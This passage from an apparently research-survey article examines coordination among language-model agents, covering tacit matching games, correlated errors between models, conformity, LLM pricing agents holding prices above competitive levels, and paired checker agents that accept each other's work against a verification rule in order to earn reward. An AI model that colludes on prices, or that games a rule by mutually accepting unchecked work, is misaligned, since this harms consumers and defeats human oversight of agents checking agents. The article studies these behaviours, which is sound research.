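This is also a weaker form of coordination than retaliation, because each partner answers only once and can't respond to the other's choice. A rise in agreement shows that a model accounts for its partner's likely choice, but not that it expects the partner to react.

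Shared defaults help partners choose the same action but make it harder for them to choose different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports this pattern in one-shot games between models that were told they were playing copies of themselves. The models generally scored above the Nash baseline in two-player games, especially when success required the same action, but the open-weight models fell below it in games that required different actions. Beating the baseline in a matching game therefore does not establish that the copies reasoned about each other.

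### Choosing from a list

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score is the rate of agreement multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement among five options scores 5. The scores below pool the answers of three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

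| Group | Amsterdam: picking → matching | Nottingham: picking → matching |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 → 1.85 | 1.20 → 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 → 2.24 | 2.21 → 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 → 1.92 | 1.99 → 2.14 |

The models' matching scores were about as high as people's or higher. But people's scores rose by 0.73 and 0.98 when they tried to match, while the models' rose by only 0.15 to 0.29, so most of the models' apparent skill at coordination was already present when nobody had asked them to coordinate.

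One Nottingham question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People's agreement rose from 29 percent when they were just picking an option to 87 percent when they were trying to match, because most of them settled on money. The models' agreement fell slightly, from 56 to 54 percent, and their most common answer when trying to match was chocolate.

Models from the same family agreed more than models from mixed families in every condition, including picking. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to less varied answers. An experimenter who compares a same-family group with a mixed one could therefore mistake a higher baseline for better coordination. A shared prompt can also raise the baseline. When the prompt told models to choose as someone from Amsterdam would, Qwen's score rose to 2.98 for picking, higher than its 2.80 for matching.

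The order of the options matters too. The models often chose whichever option came first, sometimes with the explanation that another model would probably do the same. That rule works only if both partners see the same order. Aharon and colleagues used three random orders per question, which is too few to remove the effect. If each order put a different option first, a model that always chose the first of five options would still score about 1.6, because about a third of its pairs of answers would come from the same order.

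More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced a long justification and then chose the first option anyway. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That reason can sound strategic, but it was a poor guide to what a human partner would choose, since people tended to choose 2000.

### Making the same mistakes

Two models that both answer a question correctly will agree, so researchers look at mistakes to learn what models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models answering a second set of questions, mostly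 with ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance.

On the second set, sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two.

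However, uniform choice is the wrong baseline if some wrong options draw more mistakes than others. Suppose one wrong option draws 75 percent of all mistakes and the other two draw 12.5 percent each. Two models that err independently would choose the same wrong option 59 percent of the time, almost exactly the average on the four-option questions. Misleading questions alone could therefore produce that average, although they alone could not produce the differences between pairs of models.

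Newer work uses better baselines. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) predicts agreement between two models from how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on each question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles answers while preserving each model's preference for certain option positions. It still finds signs of shared mistakes between models from different developers, but on only 46 questions.

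Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy as well. Their measure, CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer, and $n$ is the number of options. Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the sum $\sum_k p_kq_k$ averaged over all questions. If both models are right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. Observed agreement of 0.75 would give a score of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected under independence and 1 is the maximum.

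Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity, measured by a score called CAPA, rose with accuracy. CAPA treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen and all questions as equally hard, so questions that mislead most models raise the score. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the trend.

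More recent measurements also find shared errors across developers, but the size depends on the task and on the models:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judged which of two responses was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, but only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on 3.3 percent of one set of questions, far more often than their average pairwise correlation predicted.
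- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

The forecasting figure needs particular care because a forecasting error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

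*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on estimating quantities and found that their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Once a model's average error on a question was subtracted, the model's repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, so each answer was effectively an independent draw around an error specific to the question. Similar training text, question wording and mistakes in the answer key could all produce this pattern, although mistakes in the key did not seem to be the main cause.

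In all of these studies, the models answered separately, so no model's mistake could be a response to another's. Shared errors still matter when one model checks another's work, because the checker may miss the mistakes it would have made itself.

### When agents need to complement each other

Shared defaults alone will not solve a task that requires agents to act differently from one another. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 203, ten identical agents will jump between totals of 200 and 210 forever. They could succeed if seven guessed 20 and three guessed 21.

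Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several agents' guesses provide together but not separately. For example, if two people each flip a coin, neither coin alone tells you whether the two match, but both together do. One of the tests calculates

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, and $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $S$ is positive if the group's error predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. Identical agents push $S$ down, because the sum counts the same information once for each of them.

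Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroyed any stable roles but kept the round's total. Another rearranged blocks of rounds, which disrupted how the agents' guesses lined up over time. Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that each ran a binary search, halving the remaining range after every round and ignoring the other agents.

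The main experiment ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the instructions for the game, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third added a persona and an instruction to think about what others might guess. Under the third prompt, one agent chose 8 to cover the lower numbers in case others chose 9 or 10. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

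Which groups appeared to coordinate depended on the baseline. In a test on pairs of agents, 37 percent of groups showed significant synergy with the plain prompt, 44 percent with personas and 18 percent with the instruction to think about others. In a finer-grained version of the test, the plain and persona groups showed synergy after Riedl removed simple time trends, but the groups told to think about others did not. When the baseline was the binary-search agents instead, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy (p = 0.025).

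The result reverses depending on the baseline, and the binary-search baseline is more relevant because it represents what agents would do if they only followed the shared feedback. Comparison with it suggests that much of the apparent coordination under the other prompts came from agents reacting to the same signal. The evidence that the third prompt produced real complementarity is fairly weak, since it depends on a single game and on how the analysis grouped the guesses. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for this kind of test whenever developers describe a group of agents as more than the sum of its parts.

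### Following a visible majority

Agents can also come to agree because they see what others have chosen. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

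Models often prefer one label to another, especially "yes" to "no". To remove this shared bias, De Marzo and colleagues labeled the options with arbitrary letters and randomly swapped the labels. A model biased toward the letter "k" would then support each option about half the time. This worked for letters, but the preference for "yes" was too strong for swapping to remove.

For nearly every model, the chance of supporting an option followed one formula:

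$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents supporting the option minus the share supporting the other. The *majority force*, $\beta$, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60 percent support an option, an agent with $\beta=1$ chooses it about 60 percent of the time, and an agent with $\beta=3.75$ chooses it about 82 percent of the time. When $\beta$ is greater than 1, small majorities tend to grow.

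Complete agreement is harder to reach because a few agents keep choosing the other option at random. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. With $\beta=2$, about 18 of 1,000 agents would dissent at any time. The expected number of dissenters falls to about one when $\beta=\tfrac12\ln N$, where $N$ is the size of the group, which gives a $\beta$ of about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues derived this same value as the threshold for reaching agreement quickly.

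The majority force of most models weakened as groups grew, which limited how many agents could agree. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits may differ for current models.

This is *conformity*, not a shared default or reciprocity. Because the labels were shuffled, no common preference could have produced the agreement. The agents also risked nothing by leaving the majority, because dissent carried no penalty and agents without memory could not retaliate. The tendency to conform may still come from shared training, but which option wins depends on the choices the agents happen to see. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment did not test whether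 agents could resist a majority that was wrong.

Three changes to an experiment would help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Hide the others' choices | Show a false majority for the other option | Make it impossible for others to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared default | Copies still agree | The agent keeps its choice | No change |
| Conformity | Agreement disappears | The agent switches | No change |
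| Reciprocity | Agents cannot detect departures, so agreement breaks down if departing pays | The agent switches only if its strategy calls for it | An agent that knows this departs if departing pays |

Agents' default preferences can also interact with conformity. City St George's, University of London, describes experiments in which groups of agents settled on one of two words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". A prediction based on testing one agent alone would have been wrong. Observing only the final agreement would not reveal its cause either, because each agent both influences the group and is influenced by it. Econometricians call this difficulty the reflection problem.

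Conformity could also be mistaken for retaliation in a market. If one of two sellers cuts its price and the second copies it, the cut may become unprofitable even though the second seller had no strategy of punishing cuts. A market with four sellers gives a better test, because when only one of them cuts its price, a seller that follows the majority keeps its price high, while a seller using a trigger rule responds to the cut.

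## Experiments on language models that set prices

The Q-learners' market has also become the standard test for language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the first such experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 set the price for each of two sellers. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. In every period a seller saw up to 100 past periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plan and insights it had written the period before. Its instructions did not include the demand formula or disclose that the rival was a program. The model's weights never changed, so a seller could learn only from the records and notes it was shown.

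Fish and colleagues first had five models set prices as monopolists. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, so a general inability to find a good price does not explain its later behavior. Finding one is harder, though, when a rival's price keeps changing.

### Small changes to the prompt

Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the seller's top priority. The "profit prompt" repeated that goal and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more units sold. The researchers ran 21 markets with each prompt, each for 300 periods.

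Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were substantially higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. Yet when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, the sellers with the profit prompt said yes all 20 times.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt and 29 percent with the undercutting prompt. In the seven runs of each that served as a baseline for later tests, prices averaged 1.73 with the profit prompt, well above the competitive level, and 1.40 with the undercutting prompt, below it. Demand and costs were the same, so the difference came from a few words in the prompt.

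A seller's price depends on its rival as well as its prompt. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, the seller with the profit prompt charged less than it did when both sellers had that prompt. Only the rival's instructions had changed, so the seller must have responded to the rival's prices or to their effect on its own sales. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

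A newer model also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting with the profit prompt, and prices averaged 1.79.

### Looking for retaliation in the price record

To see whether sellers reward and punish each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both prices in the previous period:

$$p_{i,t}=k_i+\theta\,p_{i,t-1}+\lambda\,p_{j,t-1}+\text{error}$$

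Here $i$ is the seller, $j$ is its rival, and $k_i$ is a constant for each seller in each run. A positive $\lambda$ means a seller tends to lower its price after its rival does, and $\theta$ measures how long such a change lasts. Garra estimated the same equation for DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Model and prompt | Own last price ($\theta$) | Rival's last price ($\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.48 | 0.10 |
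| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Fish and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's behaviour was consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and with a steeper one under the prompt that led to higher prices. But the estimated reaction is too small to deter a price cut. Suppose two GPT-4 sellers with the profit prompt both charge 1.80, and one cuts to 1.61 for a single period before returning to 1.80. The cut raises its profit by about 0.037 in that period. According to the estimates, its rival then lowers its price by about 0.02, and the reduction roughly halves in each later period. This reaction costs the first seller about 0.02 in total, so the cut is profitable, and staying at 1.61 would be profitable too.

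The estimates come mostly from small, ordinary price movements. A large cut might provoke a much harsher response, but the equation cannot show this because it makes the response proportional to the cut. A positive $\lambda$ also does not distinguish punishment from copying, because a seller that moves towards its rival's last price would produce one too.

Garra's results further weaken the link between reactions and high prices. DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted more strongly with the undercutting prompt, even though that prompt led to lower prices. The same was true in periods 2 to 150, when prices were still adjusting and the reactions were larger (0.53 against 0.33). The long-run response to a lasting change in the rival's price is $\lambda/(1-\theta)$, which is about 0.95 for both DeepSeek prompts. This ratio is imprecise when $\theta$ is near 1, but it suggests that sellers with either prompt would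 eventually match almost all of a permanent price cut. If so, differences in how sellers respond to each other do not explain why one group charged more.

### Changing a seller's plan

Fish and colleagues also examined the sellers' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common with the profit prompt. Because stated reasons may not be the real ones, Fish and colleagues tested whether the text affected prices.

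Fish and colleagues restarted each of the 42 markets from an early period, between the second and the thirteenth, and replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased the seller's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Across 3,024 such trials, the seller's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The average increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt. They suggest that sellers with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars.

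Making the same replacement with sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the old notes in the same way, so the opposite effects must come from the content of the new sentences rather than from the erasure.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 acts on its written plan. It is weaker evidence that expecting retaliation kept prices high, because the new sentences also contained pricing advice. One began "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price", which a seller could follow without expecting its rival to retaliate. A cleaner test would change only the rival's expected response, for example by inserting a note that the rival has never reacted to a price cut, without recommending a price.

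### Four models in eleven markets

Lee used a shortened version of the profit prompt in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at the lowest available setting:

- Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with thinking set to "minimal"
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with extended thinking off
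- OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, with reasoning effort set to "minimal"
- DeepSeek Flash, with thinking disabled

Lee chose the four models because they were the closest available in scale and cost, but Claude still cost more than ten times as much per token as GPT. The results do not generalize to the strongest models of late 2026, or even to the same models with more reasoning.

Lee tested 11 combinations of models. Four markets had four copies of one model, six had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods had a price change of more than half a cent.

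| Sellers | Profit-based collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
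| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The best evidence of a shared default is that all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50, whichever models they faced. Opening prices varied among the other sellers, averaging 2.74 for DeepSeek and 1.87 for GPT.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00. Each seller there earned about 0.034 per period, less than half of the competitive profit of 0.08. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54. The threat of a return to competitive pricing could not have deterred this cut, because even permanent competitive pricing would have earned the seller more than staying at 3.00. Only a price war below the competitive level could have made the cut unprofitable. The sellers nevertheless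 described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. They were at 3.00 because of a shared default and stayed there because they failed to explore other prices.

In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large. Four sellers that follow this rule will move their prices together without punishing or rewarding one another.

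### How sellers answered undercutting

In most markets, prices moved far from their opening levels, and at first the sellers reacted to each other. Lee recorded each time a rival newly undercut a seller by at least one cent, and whether the seller cut its own price in the next period.

| Model | Cut after a new undercut, periods 2–30 | Cut after a new undercut, periods 31–200 | Periods with any price change, 31–200 |
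|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 27% |

After period 30, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only about one time in five. They also rarely changed prices for other reasons, and 41 percent of Claude sellers never changed their price again. Yet the words "cooperate" or "coordinate" appeared in both models' notes in about half of all periods. Claude markets had the highest index of the four single-model markets, but Claude's notes mentioned price wars in only 4 percent of periods, so high prices don't require frequent talk of price wars. In DeepSeek markets, sellers described their prices as tacit collusion both when they had settled at 1.6 to 2.2 and when they had undercut each other down to the competitive level.

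If rivals rarely respond to price cuts, a seller can raise its profit by undercutting them. In a market where everyone charges 1.91, the average for Claude, a seller that cut its price to 1.55 would raise its profit from about 0.19 to 0.29 for as long as the others held their prices. A seller that had not changed its price for a hundred periods would have no record showing this. The sellers may also have learned in the first 30 periods that rivals respond to cuts, and kept acting on that after it stopped being true. Their table of past prices covered only 20 periods, but they could pass the lesson on in their notes. A high price based on such an outdated expectation is a learning artifact, because rivals would no longer respond in the way that supposedly makes cutting unprofitable.

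However, Lee's figures do not establish that the response had disappeared. They cover only cuts made in the next period. Each of the three rivals reacts 18 percent of the time, so if they act independently, at least one reacts at once about 45 percent of the time. Many undercuts were probably too small to matter. After period 30, Gemini sellers cut their prices in the period after an undercut only 22 percent of the time, but their prices were within two cents of the undercutting rival's 48 percent of the time. Sellers also chose when to undercut, so they may have done it mainly when rivals were unlikely to respond.

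### What mixing models adds

Mixing models showed that the prices sellers settled on depended on their rivals. Claude always opened at 2.50, but it ended at an average of 2.07 alongside Gemini, 1.59 alongside DeepSeek and 1.50 alongside GPT. DeepSeek sellers averaged 1.51 among copies of themselves and 1.79 alongside Gemini. Each seller's model and prompt stayed the same whichever rivals it faced, so a default price alone can't explain these differences.

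This dependence need not involve retaliation, since a seller that follows its rivals' prices for 30 periods and then stops would also produce it. Lee's explanation is similar. Gemini starts highest and stops descending at a higher price than the others, so prices tend to settle at a higher level in markets that contain it. Varying the opening price separately would have tested this directly, but Lee did not do so. If the explanation is right, requiring Gemini sellers to open at 2.50, for example, should shrink their advantage.

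In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers undercut the Gemini sellers they faced by about six cents, and their profit index was 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. The Gemini sellers seldom retaliated, so the difference lasted. Lee compares this with price leadership, in which the firm that keeps its price up loses customers to followers that charge slightly less.

It is less clear whether mixing models lowers prices overall. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could be due to chance. No particular pair had a significant effect once Lee corrected for making seven comparisons, and the effect for Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs. The market with all four models had a significantly lower index than the single-model average on one of two tests. GPT sellers had a much clearer effect on stability. Only 11 of the 100 markets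 with them settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

### Patience and hidden prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied sellers' patience and their ability to detect a price cut, the two conditions that retaliation requires. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family in the same market as GPT-4, with ten runs per condition. The researchers set patience by writing a discount factor into the prompt.

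If a rival detects a cut only with probability $\rho$, the patience threshold for grim trigger becomes

$$\delta^*=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{(\pi^D-\pi^C)+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

where $\pi^C$ is the profit at the high price, $\pi^D$ the profit from undercutting it for one period, and $\pi^N$ the competitive profit. If detection is impossible, $\delta^*$ is 1 and no seller is patient enough.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
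|---|---|---|
| Both patient ($\delta=0.95$) | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one with $\delta=0$ | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both with $\delta=0$ | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Both patient, one unable to see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |

Prices changed in the direction the theory predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. Retaliation cannot sustain a high price if even one seller has $\delta=0$, and the formula also predicts competitive pricing when one seller cannot detect price cuts. Prices in these cases were still 7 to 10 percent above the competitive level, so something other than retaliation must account for at least part of that gap.

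The test with hidden prices also has a weakness, because a seller can still notice a drop in its own sales when its rival cuts its price. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without access to prices stayed at 1.60. The other seller noticed this, tried lower prices and settled at 1.55. A seller that attends to its rival's responses would be expected to undercut once it had learned that its rival would not respond.

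Changing a model's patience through its prompt may change more than its incentives. When Keppo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two sellers with a discount factor of zero ($\delta=0$) charged about 1.05, barely above cost. Each earned roughly 0.02 per period and could have earned about 0.08 by raising its price to 1.33 while the other seller's price stayed the same. Sellers that maximize only current profit should end up at 1.47, so the discount factor in the prompt may have led GPT-5-mini to price aggressively. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices from one of them lowered the average price only to 2.09.

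Fish and colleagues found no effect of patience. When they added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit, prices averaged 1.685 instead of 1.689. This instruction is much weaker than a discount factor of zero, because even a very patient seller prefers to be paid sooner. The sellers also mentioned price wars more often with this prompt, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

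Two further comparisons by Keppo and colleagues are hard to interpret. Language models that faced trained Q-learners did not reach stable high prices, which Keppo and colleagues attribute to incompatible signals. But frozen Q-learners also lose their high prices when they meet unfamiliar Q-learners, so the collapse may be weak evidence about language models. In the second comparison, adding sellers appeared to break up collusion, but the reported figures understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level because they all use the competitive price for two sellers. By that benchmark, prices were 36 percent too high with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Measured against the competitive price for each market size (about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31), the excess was about 46, 23 and 16 percent.

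Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify why the models charge high prices, and argue that the prices themselves are what matters to consumers. Their results suggest that no single cause explains the high prices. If the models were only following a fixed default, hiding prices would not change what they charge. Fear of retaliation alone would not keep prices high when one seller has no reason to fear it.

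Garra's tests of possible regulation support the first of these points. Garra deducted a penalty for persistent high prices from the sellers' profits without telling them, and the average price with the profit prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.51. The sellers' plans showed no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty, so they were apparently responding only to lower profits. An explicit warning about an antitrust regulator lowered the price less, to 1.58. Each condition had only seven runs. By contrast, in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, an instruction to avoid collusion brought patient GPT-5-mini sellers down to 1.04. But Lee cites governance experiments with quantity-setting sellers in which a prohibition in the prompt did not work.

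### How the model is deployed

The same model can behave differently depending on the information it receives and how it gives its answer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested this with identical products, where the cheapest seller wins all the buyers. This gives sellers an especially strong incentive to undercut each other, and most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price, which is close to cost.

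In one deployment, the model received the raw record of recent periods, including rivals' prices, and chose a new price every period. Two sellers deployed this way could keep prices high. In another, the model received a summary of its own past profits. Once every 25 periods, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and the program drew its prices at random from that distribution. Two sellers deployed this way moved towards the competitive price.

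This is consistent with retaliation, which requires a seller to notice individual price cuts and respond to them. But the two deployments differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Bichler and colleagues also built a simple program that reproduces the second kind of seller without modelling how its rival will respond. It keeps most of its previous price distribution, shifts some weight towards recently profitable prices, and only occasionally tries slightly higher ones.

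This inertia preserves whatever price level a market has reached. Here that level was low because failed attempts at high prices shifted the distribution downwards. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude sellers started with high prices and then almost stopped adjusting them, so inertia could have helped keep their prices high.

Bichler and colleagues found behaviour that makes sense only if a seller takes account of its rival's reaction. When language models faced a simple program that always slightly undercut them, they raised their prices, and the program raised its price too. With identical products, the more expensive seller earns nothing, so the increase was profitable only because it changed what the rival did next. The strategy involved no punishment.

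### Combining the tests

Each of these designs leaves at least two explanations open. Rewording the prompt can change a seller's default, how much it explores and its predictions of rivals' reactions. Mixing models shows whether a settled price depends on rivals, but changes the opening price and the reactions at the same time. Hiding rivals' prices makes retaliation harder, but also removes the information a seller needs to copy them. A forced undercut would measure the reaction directly, but Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, Lee, and Garra did not use one.

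The most informative combination would be a forced undercut in markets with visible and with hidden rival prices, repeated with copies of one model and with mixed models, all with the same prompt. Experimenters could save a market after its prices have settled, override one seller's choice with a lower price, and let the market continue. Because language models choose partly at random, they would need to repeat this many times and compare the results with continuations in which they changed nothing. The explanations predict different results:

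| Explanation | Rivals after the forced cut | The seller that cut | Markets with hidden prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Lower their prices enough to make the cut unprofitable | Returns to the high price | Prices are lower from the start |
| Exploration failure | React too little to make the cut unprofitable | Keeps the lower price once its records show a higher profit | Prices stay high |
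| Shared default | Keep their usual prices | Returns to its usual price even though the cut paid | Prices stay high, at a level that depends on the model |
| Copying | Move towards the lower price, and would also follow a forced rise | Moves towards wherever its rivals are | Prices no longer move together |

The cut should last long enough for the seller to see its effect on profit. Experimenters should also try cuts of several sizes, because a reaction to a one-cent cut is weak evidence of the reaction to a cut from 1.91 to 1.55. In the markets with hidden prices, demand should vary at random so that sellers cannot work out a rival's price from their own sales. Mixed markets would show whether a model retaliates only against copies of itself. A separate run with the same fixed opening price for every model would show how much the final price depends on the opening price.

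## Agents that exchange messages: experiments and incidents

The sellers in the pricing experiments could not write to each other, so researchers had to infer any coordination from prices. When agents exchange messages, the transcript may contain an agreement in the agents' own words. But agents may agree on one thing and do another, or leave the plan out of their messages, so some researchers look for signs of coordination in the models' internal activations. Agents may also exchange many messages and still each find the same workaround independently, because they face the same obstacle and reward. A message contributed to the behavior only if an agent read it and would have acted differently without it.

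### A rule that nobody can follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang set up such an obstacle in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), where pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a shorter version, with one type of task instead of three and two rounds of messages instead of five.

In Cahyono's version, two agents called Alice and Bob each test a small program and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of its partner's tool use. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message holds only 200, so the rule permits only rejection. However, the reward favours acceptance. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if the partner's verdict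 on the agent's work is correct.

Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept, which happened in 94 percent of runs across ten models. They distinguish episodes that began with an explicit agreement from those that began when one agent privately relaxed the rule. To find explicit agreements, a language model checks the messages for one of two exchanges: either one agent promises to accept and the other promises the same in return, or one agent proposes a shared rule for accepting and the other approves it. Unrelated promises and unanswered proposals don't count. One pair of Gemini agents met the standard when one wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable" and the other consented.

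Neither route requires reciprocity, because each agent already earns more reward by accepting the other's work than by rejecting it. If Bob's work is right 90 percent of the time, Alice earns an average of 9 points by accepting it and 1 by rejecting it, whatever Bob decides about hers. Bob could punish a rejection by rejecting her work in later episodes, but accepting would be better for her even without that threat. Two agents that learn independently from this reward should both end up accepting.

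### Resuming saved histories

To find out what keeps the behaviour going, Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second episode of mutual acceptance. He resumed the same history several times, changing one factor each time, so the pair's starting point could not explain differences between runs. There were 45 histories, 15 each from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and 1,325 runs. Most runs continued for five episodes. Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted each other's work, so any acceptance that continued after a change came from what the agents had learned in the game.

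The table gives the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each acceptance | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
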